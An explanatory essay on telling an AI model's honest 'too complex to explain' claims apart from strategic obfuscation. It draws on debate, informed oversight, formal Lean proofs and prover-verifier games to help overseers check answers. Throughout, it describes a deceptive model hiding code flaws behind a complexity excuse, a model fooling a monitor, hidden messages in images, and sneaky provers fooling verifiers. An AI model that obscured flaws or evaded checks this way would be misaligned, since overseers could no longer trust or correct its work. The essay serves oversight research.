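# Telling honest complexity apart from strategic obfuscation in AI answers

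## Why honest and deceptive models can give the same excuse

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now produce work that their users could not have produced themselves, but someone still has to decide whether to rely on it. This is part of the general problem of scalable oversight, which is how a weaker overseer, often a person with limited time, can supervise a stronger AI system. One awkward case is when a model, asked why its answer is right, replies that the answer is true but the reason is too complex to explain.

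Suppose an engineer at a payments company asks a model to rewrite a large part of the company's code. The model changes several hundred files and states that the result is safe to deploy. When she asks for the argument, it replies that the argument runs to 10,000 steps and that any shorter version would leave out something that matters. At a minute a step, reading it would take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks, but she has to approve or reject the change by Friday.

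The model's reply is a complexity excuse, a claim that an answer is true but too complex to explain. The term covers any such claim, whoever makes it and whether or not it is correct, so "excuse" is not an accusation here. Honest complexity means that the answer is true and the model cannot give an explanation the checker can follow. Strategic obfuscation means that the model makes an answer hard to check, or claims that it is, to hide a flaw.

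The excuse alone does little to distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one. A deceptive model that can predict what an honest one would say can say the same thing, with the same tone and number of steps. A statement supports a conclusion only if it is more likely when the conclusion is true than when it is false, so an excuse that is easy to copy provides little evidence. The excuse should even count slightly against the answer in fields where most true answers have short explanations. An honest model would usually just give the short explanation, while a false answer has no sound explanation, though a deceptive model may prefer to invent a short, plausible one. For a very large code change, a true claim of safety may well need a long argument, so the excuse should barely change the engineer's confidence in either direction.

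### Three situations behind the same words

Suppose first that the model is honest and right: the change is safe and all 10,000 steps hold.

The model may instead be honestly reporting its best estimate, but with a wrong step somewhere in its argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how small such an error can be with a hypothetical code review. A dispute over a large change narrows to one library function, and then to whether the production version of the library behaves as documented. A model that relied on the documentation could be wrong about the whole change without intending to mislead anyone.

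The model may instead be deceptive. In that case, the change has a flaw, the model has information pointing to it, and it talks about 10,000 steps to keep the engineer from looking.

A model can make the same false statement for different reasons, and the output alone does not show which one applies. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. Shi and colleagues conclude that the distinction depends on which explanation of the output is best supported, and that establishing this takes other evidence,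 such as how the model behaves when incentives change or what its internal activations look like.

The middle version of the supplement story shows that the line between mistake and deception is blurry. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses a harder case, in which a model summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which then makes the decision. The experimenters biased the training data so that favouring applicants of certain nationalities earned reward, and the model learned to do so in a way that fooled a monitor. It might have planned the concealment, or it might equally have learned to describe some nationalities more critically without any plan to conceal. A habit of saying "too complex to explain" could arise in the same way, if that reply happened to end awkward questions during training.

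The answer on Friday should be no whether the model is mistaken or deceptive, but the difference matters more for how the engineer should search. A deceptive model would put the flaw where she is unlikely to look. An honest mistake could be expected to fall more or less anywhere, including places where a reviewer would notice it, though training may reduce this difference. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which concerns AI systems doing safety research, argues that optimisation pressure concentrates a model's errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If training removes the errors that reviewers notice, the ones they miss remain, so a well-hidden flaw does not prove that it was hidden deliberately.

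### Why an honest model may be unable to explain

Honest complexity has several causes, and they leave the checker in quite different positions.

The simplest kind of difficulty is length. The engineer could easily follow any one of the 10,000 steps, but she could not follow them all. The model in the example claims this kind of difficulty. It is the most hopeful kind, because the argument at least exists in a form she could check piece by piece.

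Sometimes the checker lacks the concepts needed to follow a short argument. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), a report on experiments with human debaters, observe that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that earns the same confidence from a layperson at every step. The expert's argument is short because it uses concepts the layperson doesn't have. Without them it gets longer, perhaps too long for even the expert to find an error in it.

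There may also be no argument to give. Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning through steps and by learning from data and generalising. The discussion under their post gives the example of someone who has done many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. That feeling can be reliable, but it rests on experience with past problems rather than on a chain of steps. Language models learn much of what they can do in this second way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its models learn their own strategies during training, and acknowledges that these strategies are inscrutable to the developers. If the payments model judges the change safe because it resembles thousands of safe changes in its training data, any 10,000-step argument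 it gave would be one it built afterwards.

Finally, a model may be unable to report its own processing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes mixed results on whether models have privileged access, meaning knowledge of their own inner states that an outside observer of the same behaviour would lack. In one experiment it covers, researchers fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and found signs of such access. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and each model's judgments matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. When experimenters planted hints about the answer in the prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

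Two studies from the summer and autumn of 2026 disturbed a model's computation and tested whether the model reported the disturbance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tried this on eight models with publicly available weights and found that none reported the disturbances reliably. The information was present but did not reach the report, since a signal inside the model, at the point where it writes its answer, separated real disturbances from sham ones without error. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found a more favourable case, in which reports did depend causally on the internal state they described. Intervening on particular internal components changed whether the model reported a disturbance and where it located it. Both studies used artificial disturbances, and reporting one of those seems much easier than recounting why a long chain of reasoning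 led to a conclusion. Even the favourable result therefore gives the engineer little reason to trust a model's account of how it reached its verdict.

An honest model's explanation can also differ from the process that produced its answer, so such a gap is not a sign of deception. Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest debater may reach a conclusion by intuition and shortcuts, then have to justify it to a judge in another way. An argument built after the fact can still be valid. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) accept that an explanation need not describe how the model produced its answer, and ask instead whether a person can check what the explanation contains.

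### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano use a question about prime numbers to show how hard it can be to tell a good long argument from a bad one. RSA-2048 is a number 2,048 binary digits long, the product of two secret primes, which a security company published as a challenge. Finding the primes is far beyond any published effort, but checking a proposed factor takes a single division. The largest such number that anyone had factored by September 2026 was RSA-260, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* Some of these numbers are named for their count of decimal digits and others for their count of binary digits, as Cook explains in *New RSA number factored*; RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, or 862 binary ones. By Cook's figures, breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 8.6 billion times as much effort as breaking one the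 size of RSA-260.

However, efficient tests can show that a number is composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding those factors.

Two debaters, Honest and Dishonest, argue over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. Honest runs a primality test, which identifies the number as composite. Honest then proves that the test is always correct when it identifies a composite, by arguing that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies this. Dishonest argues that RSA-2048 has no such factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. Dishonest picks X so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is about equally likely to lie on either side.

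Honest can be sure that at least one of Dishonest's claims is false, but cannot say which, because reliably identifying the false claim would amount to factoring the number. Suppose both claims are about the smaller of the number's two prime factors, which has at most 1,024 binary digits. Anyone who could always identify the false claim could halve the range containing that factor with each answer, and would have the factor after about 1,024 answers.

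Dishonest then gives the same reply as Honest, saying that one of the steps in the primality proof must be wrong but that it is hard to know which. If the debaters keep splitting their arguments into smaller ones, both disputes end with one side asserting a small claim and the other granting that it is probably right but might not be. Every such claim in Honest's argument is correct, and so is almost every one in Dishonest's, so a judge who checks a few will most likely see only true statements either way. Barnes and Christiano could not find a clever way for their procedure to tell the two arguments apart, short of checking enough steps of the honest one to be satisfied that none is wrong, and a judge who can do that does not need a debate.

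An obfuscated argument, like Dishonest's, is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side can find the false step. The payments model could build one without much ingenuity. It could divide the range of possible inputs in half, claim separately that each half contains no input that makes the new code fail, and then split each half again. If one rare input does cause a failure, nearly every claim in the resulting tree of claims is still true.

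Barnes and Christiano do not think their example would cause trouble in practice, because the two arguments look different in kind. Honest might persuade the judge that errors in a primality proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is some evidence for the proof but very little for an argument that no factors exist. A judge could also learn to distrust any argument that splits an enormous range and declares each part empty. Barnes and Christiano worry about arguments that lack such a giveaway. Mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years, and Barnes and Christiano report that they could construct well-disguised obfuscated arguments for the physics questions in their human debates. An argument's form can therefore sometimes warn a judge, but a respectable form is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

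### The informed oversight problem

Christiano described the underlying difficulty in 2016 and called it informed oversight. An overseer scores an agent's actions, and training pushes the agent toward whatever scores well. The score should reflect how good an action is, but it may not, because the agent can choose the action using information the overseer doesn't have.

His main example was plagiarism, which Saunders restates in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. The agent must write an original critical analysis using the books in a library, and the overseer can look at only a small fraction of the books when scoring the result. A copied essay may read as well as an original one. The two differ in how they were written, which the text does not show.

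The other standard example involves steganography, the hiding of a message inside harmless-looking data. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a wiki entry, describes a hypothetical overseer who wants pictures of cats without hidden messages but cannot detect such messages, and so has to give every cat picture the same score. If the score is high, it rewards the agent even for pictures that contain messages, and if it is low, it fails to reward clean ones. Making the overseer smarter does not necessarily help. The entry compares the situation to a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to perform but infeasible to reverse. An agent that uses such a function to produce a string has information about the string's origin that even a smarter overseer cannot recover from the string alone.

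A comment under Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same entry, makes a distinction that applies to the 10,000-step case. Some good answers have a short proof, which the overseer can reward the agent for revealing. But in the hidden-message example, a short proof can show that a picture contains a message, not that it is clean. Code safety is usually closer to the cat pictures. A single input that makes the payment service charge a customer twice shows that the change is unsafe, but there is no similarly short proof that it is safe. An honest model therefore has little proof to offer, and a deceptive model has good reason not to reveal the input.

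Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* describes a problem with rewarding explanations as a remedy. If the agent earns reward both for a well-rated action and for an informative explanation, the two rewards conflict whenever a full explanation would lower the rating. The agent may then choose actions that are easy to explain over better ones, or choose actions that look good and withhold the explanation.

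In *Improbable Oversight*, Saunders also proposes making the punishment larger as detection becomes less likely. If plagiarism gains the agent 1 point and the overseer catches it one time in a thousand, a penalty of 1,000 points is just enough to make plagiarism a losing bet. This requires some real chance of detection and an agent that correctly anticipates the penalty. Saunders warns that an agent unsure whether an action is forbidden would prefer actions whose faults, if any, are harder to detect. The method also applies to training, so the engineer can't use it on a single answer from a finished model.

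### Completeness and soundness

The choice jessicat describes, one score for all cat pictures, has a counterpart in the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that dates from the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a prover argues for an answer and a weaker party, the verifier, decides whether to accept it. In the running example, the model is the prover and the engineer is the verifier.

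A procedure for deciding whether to accept an answer must be complete and sound. It is complete if it accepts true answers that are honestly defended. It is sound if it rejects false answers however the prover defends them, even if the prover copies an honest model's manner. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc require their procedure to accept a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ, and a false claim with probability at most δ.

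An engineer could treat every complexity excuse the same way, without using any information about the answer itself. If she accepts them all, she has perfect completeness (γ is 0), but δ is 1, because any false answer gets through if the model calls it too complex to explain. If she rejects them all, no false answer gets through because of an excuse, so δ is 0. But γ is 1, because she also rejects every true answer whose argument she can't follow, which may include much of the work she wanted a powerful model for.

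To accept more true answers and reject more false ones, an engineer needs checks that true answers pass more often than false ones. Even good checks sometimes reject true answers, because an honest model may answer a fair question badly or a tired engineer may misread a good answer. Zhang and colleagues show that each added check makes a false claim less likely to get through but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, whatever happened in earlier rounds. It will then pass twenty checks in a row less than once in a million attempts. A true claim that passes each check 98% of the time will pass all twenty only about 67% of the time.

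Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to give up some completeness. Their procedure is a form of debate in which two models argue over an answer before a weaker judge. It rejects any argument that small errors in its parts could overturn, even a correct one, because it cannot distinguish the correct ones from the incorrect. For example, it would reject a chain of 10,000 steps that fails if any one step fails. An honest model could still get the code change accepted, but it would have to find a different argument for the same conclusion, one that holds even if a few steps are wrong.

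## Checking an answer without understanding why it is true

The engineer needs to know by Friday whether the code change is safe. She doesn't need to understand why if she has another way to find out, so it makes sense to look for one before spending time on the model's argument.

Explaining, proving and checking are different activities, although a good textbook proof does all three at once. Explaining an answer means giving someone the reason it is true in a form they can follow. Proving it means deriving it from accepted premises by valid steps, even if nobody can take in the whole derivation. Checking it means running a procedure that a false answer would probably fail. In an essay on proof, the mathematician Andrew Granville quotes Aristotle's requirement that premises be "explanatory of the conclusion", as well as a modern description on which each line need only follow simply from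 earlier lines or theorems. A 10,000-step argument could meet the modern standard and fail Aristotle's. A check may need no explanation at all. For example, multiplying two primes can confirm a factorisation without showing how anyone found the factors.

If a check works, it doesn't matter whether the model is honest. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes this as moving trust from the producer of a result to its checker. For example, a reader can confirm a factor of a number by division, even if a deceptive model supplied it.

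### Tests, predictions and repetition

Some answers are hard to find but easy to test. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives a simplified drug search as an example. Suppose a molecule must pass 40 laboratory tests, and each candidate has an independent one-half chance of passing each test. About one candidate in a trillion passes them all, so finding a good molecule by trial means testing about a trillion candidates, while confirming that one is good takes 40 tests.

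Complexity does not excuse a model from giving evidence for an answer that can be checked without understanding why it is true. If the payments model reported that the old code contained a bug too complex to explain, the engineer could ask for an input that triggers the bug and run the code on it. If the model could not produce such an input, she would have good reason to doubt the claim.

No single input can show that the new code is safe, but she can test predictions that follow from that claim. Suppose the model predicts that the new code will give the same results as the old on last month's two million transactions. She can replay them, and a single difference would refute the prediction. If all the results matched, she would learn a lot about ordinary transactions but much less about rare ones. About 82% of the time, a replay of that size would miss a flaw that affects one transaction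 in ten million. If a deceptive model could guess which data she would use, it might also design the flaw so that those transactions don't trigger it.

She could instead have a second team or a different model write the change from the same requirements, then compare the two versions. Agreement is good evidence to the extent that the two would make different mistakes. If both relied on the same wrong page of documentation, they would agree and both be wrong.

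### The Riemann hypothesis proof

A formal proof is written in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. The main language used in the 2026 cases is Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended. A small part of Lean, the kernel, does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry that this is just one computer checking another's work. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The kernel also works quite differently from an AI model, because it applies fixed logical rules instead of guessing.

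On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with the company's model, Claude, is close to a pure case of honest complexity. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in some 175,000 files, only one of which contained comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. No mathematical paper came with it, and Alpöge said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

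The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an inert export, a copy of the proof's logical content without the original source files, in case those files contained malicious code. That precaution is worth copying with any untrusted prover, because a Lean source file is a program and could interfere with the software that checks it.

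Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the files himself and ran further checks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one checker accepted the proof in about 3 minutes and another in about 28. At the engineer's rate of one line a minute, one person would need about 140 working years to read the proof.

Mathematicians had already begun to treat a finished Lean check as a condition for announcing a result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with its results fully written in Lean. The theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related questions, released three results with Lean-verified proofs but held back a fourth because its verification had not finished.

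### What a shorter proof shows about the excuse

Alpöge's announcement included a complexity excuse, that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. News reports repeated the figure, but three days later he said it had been a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He also said that the Lean code was full of "garbage" and that the argument could probably be made much simpler. Verifying an answer does not test the excuse that comes with it. Here the checkers' certificate for the theorem was sound, but it did not cover how long an explanation had to be.

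The first attempt to shorten the proof suggested that its length was necessary. Volunteers used automatic tools to delete code that the final theorem did not use, but according to ITHome this removed at most about 8% of the lines, and the trimmed version never compiled. Then, on November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two versions they had rewritten with Claude. One, meant to be readable, has about 300,000 lines, and the other has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across the old file boundaries, and then packed the definitions up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*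 (2026).

"I have no shorter argument" is a much weaker claim than "no shorter argument exists." On November 20, the weaker claim could have been true and sincere, while the stronger one would have been false, although a reasonable person might have believed it after seeing the volunteers' results. To know that no shorter argument exists, a model would have to rule out arguments that use ideas nobody has had yet, which it can hardly ever do. The engineer should therefore give the stronger claim little weight, but finding a simpler argument later doesn't show that the model was deceptive.

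Asking for another attempt also seems worthwhile, particularly where a machine can recheck the result each time. In the autumn of 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a question from 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. According to the startup's announcement, which Jack Clark quotes, the system improved its own result twice after the proof checker Lean had accepted the first proof. Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check.

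A shorter proof may still be hard to understand. When the 76,000-line version came out, no mathematician had read it through. Rubinstein has since explained the central argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, and two reconstructions in ordinary mathematical language run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the work on both reconstructions, and no independent reviewer has checked either in full.

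### When the proof is about something else

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. The article from noze lists three problems that this guarantee doesn't rule out. A file can contain added axioms, which assume something that should have been proved. It can also contain shortcuts, such as the placeholder "sorry", which lets through a missing proof and everything built on it. And the formal statement may not be the claim that people care about. Simple commands reveal added axioms, but only a person can judge whether the statement is the right one, and a mistake there produces no error message.

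The Riemann proof was well protected against the risk that its formal statement didn't match the actual hypothesis. The prover did not choose the wording, because the formal statement was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before. Sutherland confirmed that the proof targets that statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. He also tried using it to derive another statement known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a useful test because a subtly wrong definition would probably make the derivation fail.

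The proof of an extension of the result that the company Axiom Math announced on November 29 assumes three extra axioms, which stand for published theorems. An independent check confirmed that the code builds and that it uses exactly those three extra axioms. According to Root.cz, someone still had to compare each axiom with the theorem it stands for, because an axiom even slightly stronger than the published theorem would leave a gap in the proof.

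For the payments code, the model might supply a formal proof that no request ever leads to two charges. But a customer who taps the button twice sends two requests, and the service could charge her once for each even though the theorem is true and every step of its proof is valid. An honest model might choose that statement because it misunderstood the engineer, and a deceptive one might choose it because it is true and sounds like the right one. Either way, the engineer has to read the statement and its assumptions closely, or preferably write them herself. That could be a page or two instead of 10,000 steps, which is most of the benefit of a formal proof.

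Many questions have no formal statement to prove. The engineer may want to know whether to deploy before the holidays, or whether a supplier will still be in business in three years. She can test a forecast only after the date has passed, which is usually too late for the decision. Even then, if an event forecast at 70% doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence against the forecast. A second adviser who reaches the same view independently adds some evidence, but advisers often share sources and assumptions.

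Even a correct answer to the right question may not be enough. After checking the certificate for the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians still had to work out the reasoning and how it fits with the rest of their subject. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires a solution to be published, scrutinized for at least two years and generally accepted before it awards its $1 million prize. In the engineer's case, a proof of safety covers only one version of the code. If nobody on her team understands why that version is safe, the next person to edit it will have little idea which changes would make it unsafe.

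### Whether every truth has an explanation

The Riemann proof turned out to have a much shorter form, and perhaps every true answer has a manageable explanation that someone could find with enough effort. If so, honest complexity would always be temporary. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a principle that would support this idea, which is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the decimal digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, he would expect an explanation to exist, though perhaps not a proof.

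Eric Neyman stated the idea as a precise conjecture in 2025, in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The center (ARC) is a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, networks of logic gates that never turn two different inputs into the same output. A reversible circuit C with 3n-bit inputs and outputs has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

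A circuit is very unlikely to have this property by chance. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 2^(−n) chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none does is about e^(−2^n), which for n = 10 is roughly one in 10^445. But some circuits have the property for a good reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because the zeros at the end of an input become ones in the output.

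The conjecture is that a single fast procedure V can recognise all such circuits with the help of a hint. V receives the circuit and a string of advice, and must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Two conditions must hold:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

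Property P has the same form as the claim that the payments code is safe, since both say that no input leads to a certain kind of output. In the terms of interactive proofs, V has perfect completeness but weak soundness, because it has to reject only most random circuits and may accept a false claim about a circuit with suspicious structure. Neyman's example is a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. By the same kind of estimate, about 37% of such circuits have property P. V has to accept these, and nothing obvious separates them from the other 63%, so V will presumably accept the others too. A deceptive prover who could choose the circuit would choose one of the 63%. Even if the conjecture is true, it does not give the engineer a safe way to check a model's code.

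Requiring V to reject every circuit without the property would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this would mean that if every circuit with a bad input has a short proof that one exists, then every circuit without a bad input has a short proof that none exists. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does ARC. If they are right, some circuits have no bad input but also no short proof of this in any proof system.

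The conjecture remains open. Many theoretical computer scientists think it is false, according to the discussion under *a computational no coincidence principle*, a forum copy of Neyman's post. ARC's researchers report there that small circuits with property P have very obvious structure, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about large ones. Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) offers a version for neural networks and takes no position on whether it holds.

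One commenter objects that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than "we checked it and its true", and that the ones mathematicians study are unusually tidy. The reply is that the principle covers only facts too surprising to be luck. A 10-bit description can pick out any one of 1,024 possibilities, so about ten should have a one-in-a-hundred property by chance, and those need no explanation. This seems to me a fair answer to the commenter's examples, but the conjecture still rests mainly on intuition and on the record of mathematics so far.

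An explanation may also exist without anyone being able to find it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026, thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but puts the chance that finding them for neural networks is tractable at less than even. The explanations ARC wants also need not be readable by people. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning hidden structure into usable advice. An honest model could therefore be right that it cannot explain an answer, even if Gowers's principle is true.

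The same post describes an obstacle that matters more for strategic obfuscation. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does on each input. If someone disguised a neural network this way, ARC's methods of analysis would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to watch networks during training, while the structure is forming. The engineer can more simply refuse code that looks needlessly hard to read and ask for a rewrite.

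### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Sometimes a prover has a good reason to withhold an explanation that the checker could follow. For example, an employer may need to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights without seeing the worker's medical records. The obstacle is confidentiality rather than complexity, but the checker still needs to be sure of the answer while learning as little as possible. In the extreme case, a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

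Cryptographers have built such proofs for ordinary computations, including running large language models. These proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer, but not that the answer is correct. Chiesa and colleagues studied the harder case in which correctness depends on an outside source, such as a physician's judgment or a laboratory test. They proved that zero-knowledge checking is impossible in general for this case, even if the verifier can work for much longer than the original computation took.

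The molecule example illustrates their argument. Suppose a model claims to have a secret molecule that passes every test. A cheating model could pick a molecule at random, pretend it had passed, and otherwise behave exactly as an honest model would. The verifier can catch the lie only by ordering a test on that molecule, which requires specifying the molecule. So a verifier careful enough to catch the cheat will also learn the secret from an honest model. The result extends to debate.

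Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the problem. If the laboratory digitally signs each result, anyone can confirm that the result is genuine without repeating the test. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, this makes zero-knowledge checking possible for every computation of this kind and keeps the verifier's work short. However, everyone has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to protect its key. The engineer can use part of this idea without advanced cryptography. If the payments model reports that the new code passed its tests, she can accept only results signed by the company's own test server, provided that the model has no access to the server's key.

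## Asking for a version that a weaker checker can follow

If no test or formal proof has settled whether the code change is safe, the engineer can ask the model for a simpler version of its argument, one that she or a small model could check. This is worth trying because the first version of the Riemann proof was more than 200 times as long as it needed to be. But the model has to be able to write for a weaker reader, and training it to give right answers doesn't teach it to do this.

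Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, and it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the text was largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most.

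A child can follow a good solution to any of these problems, so the training must have made the model's solutions hard to follow. Even an honest report that a model can't explain its answer may therefore reflect how the model writes rather than how hard the question is.

### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

To remedy this, Kirchner and colleagues adapt a prover-verifier game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. The game aims to make reasoning legible, meaning easy for a weaker checker to follow and verify. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility in terms of completeness and soundness, but require soundness only against provers of the same kind as the one in training.

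The game needs problems with known answers. Half of them go to the prover and half to the verifier, and training runs in rounds:

1. The developers train a small verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. They train the prover, a single large model whose prompt gives it one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
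3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's examples, reset both models to their starting state and begin the next round.

The reward that worked best depends first on whether the solution convinces the verifier. V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1. If V′ is positive, the helpful prover earns V′ for a correct answer and −V′ for an incorrect one, and the sneaky prover earns the reverse. For example, when V′ is 0.8, the helpful prover earns 0.8 if the answer is correct and −0.8 if it is incorrect.

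Early sneaky solutions were clumsy. One, written in broken sentences, added 45 and 90 to get 110. One from a later round calculated how two flatmates would split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. It added up the rooms correctly but gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps followed correctly from that error, giving four gallons instead of three and a share of $100 each instead of $75.

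If the sneaky prover has a recognisable style, the verifier can also learn from such examples to detect that style instead of checking the mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues tested for this with a very small classifier that guessed which prover had written a solution. They measured its performance by AUROC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect separation of two groups. The classifier's AUROC came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 in the last, so by then the verifier had to rely on something other than style. With a different reward, the two provers remained easy to tell apart throughout, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

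Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power gave similar results. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers, some of which wrote gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

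Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game reaches equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The proof assumes provers that can produce any solution, and training real networks is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium. The researchers therefore tested their verifiers by training new sneaky provers to fool them, for up to 8,000 steps. After the initial round, none of these provers fooled a verifier one hundredth the prover's size. Some could still fool a verifier one thousandth the prover's size until the fourth round. A longer or cleverer attack might have succeeded.

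### The human tests and the legibility tax

No person judged solutions during training, but the results carried over to people. In the main test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they made about 16,000 judgments. They became faster and more accurate as the helpful prover went through more rounds of training. By the end, the prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and the prover solved many more problems.

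The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. In a pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit, accuracy on these solutions fell over the rounds. The participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue may explain some of the fall. But flaws that a small model misses may well be hard for people to see too. The training makes the verifier harder to fool, but not the engineer. A developer who runs the game also ends up with a model that is good at writing subtly wrong solutions.

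The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to give answers a weaker checker can verify. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the original result at about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct, so a user would lose a quarter of the correct answers in exchange for being able to check the rest.

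A similar tension appears, less sharply, in models not trained for legibility. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models. They gave small models progressively longer opening portions of each piece and recorded how often they then reached the right answer. The more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the small models, with a rank correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th in usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was one exception, tying for third in accuracy and ranking first in usefulness. A comparison between existing models also can't show that greater accuracy causes reasoning to be less useful.

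Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether complete solutions were correct. In competition mathematics, the models judged more accurately when the solutions came from the reasoners whose work had helped them most. In graduate-level science, this relation disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because a small model can recheck a line of algebra but not a chemistry fact it never learned. Similarly, a simpler account can spell out every step for a human reader, but the reader still needs an independent way to check the facts it relies on.

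### Leaving the solver alone and training a translator

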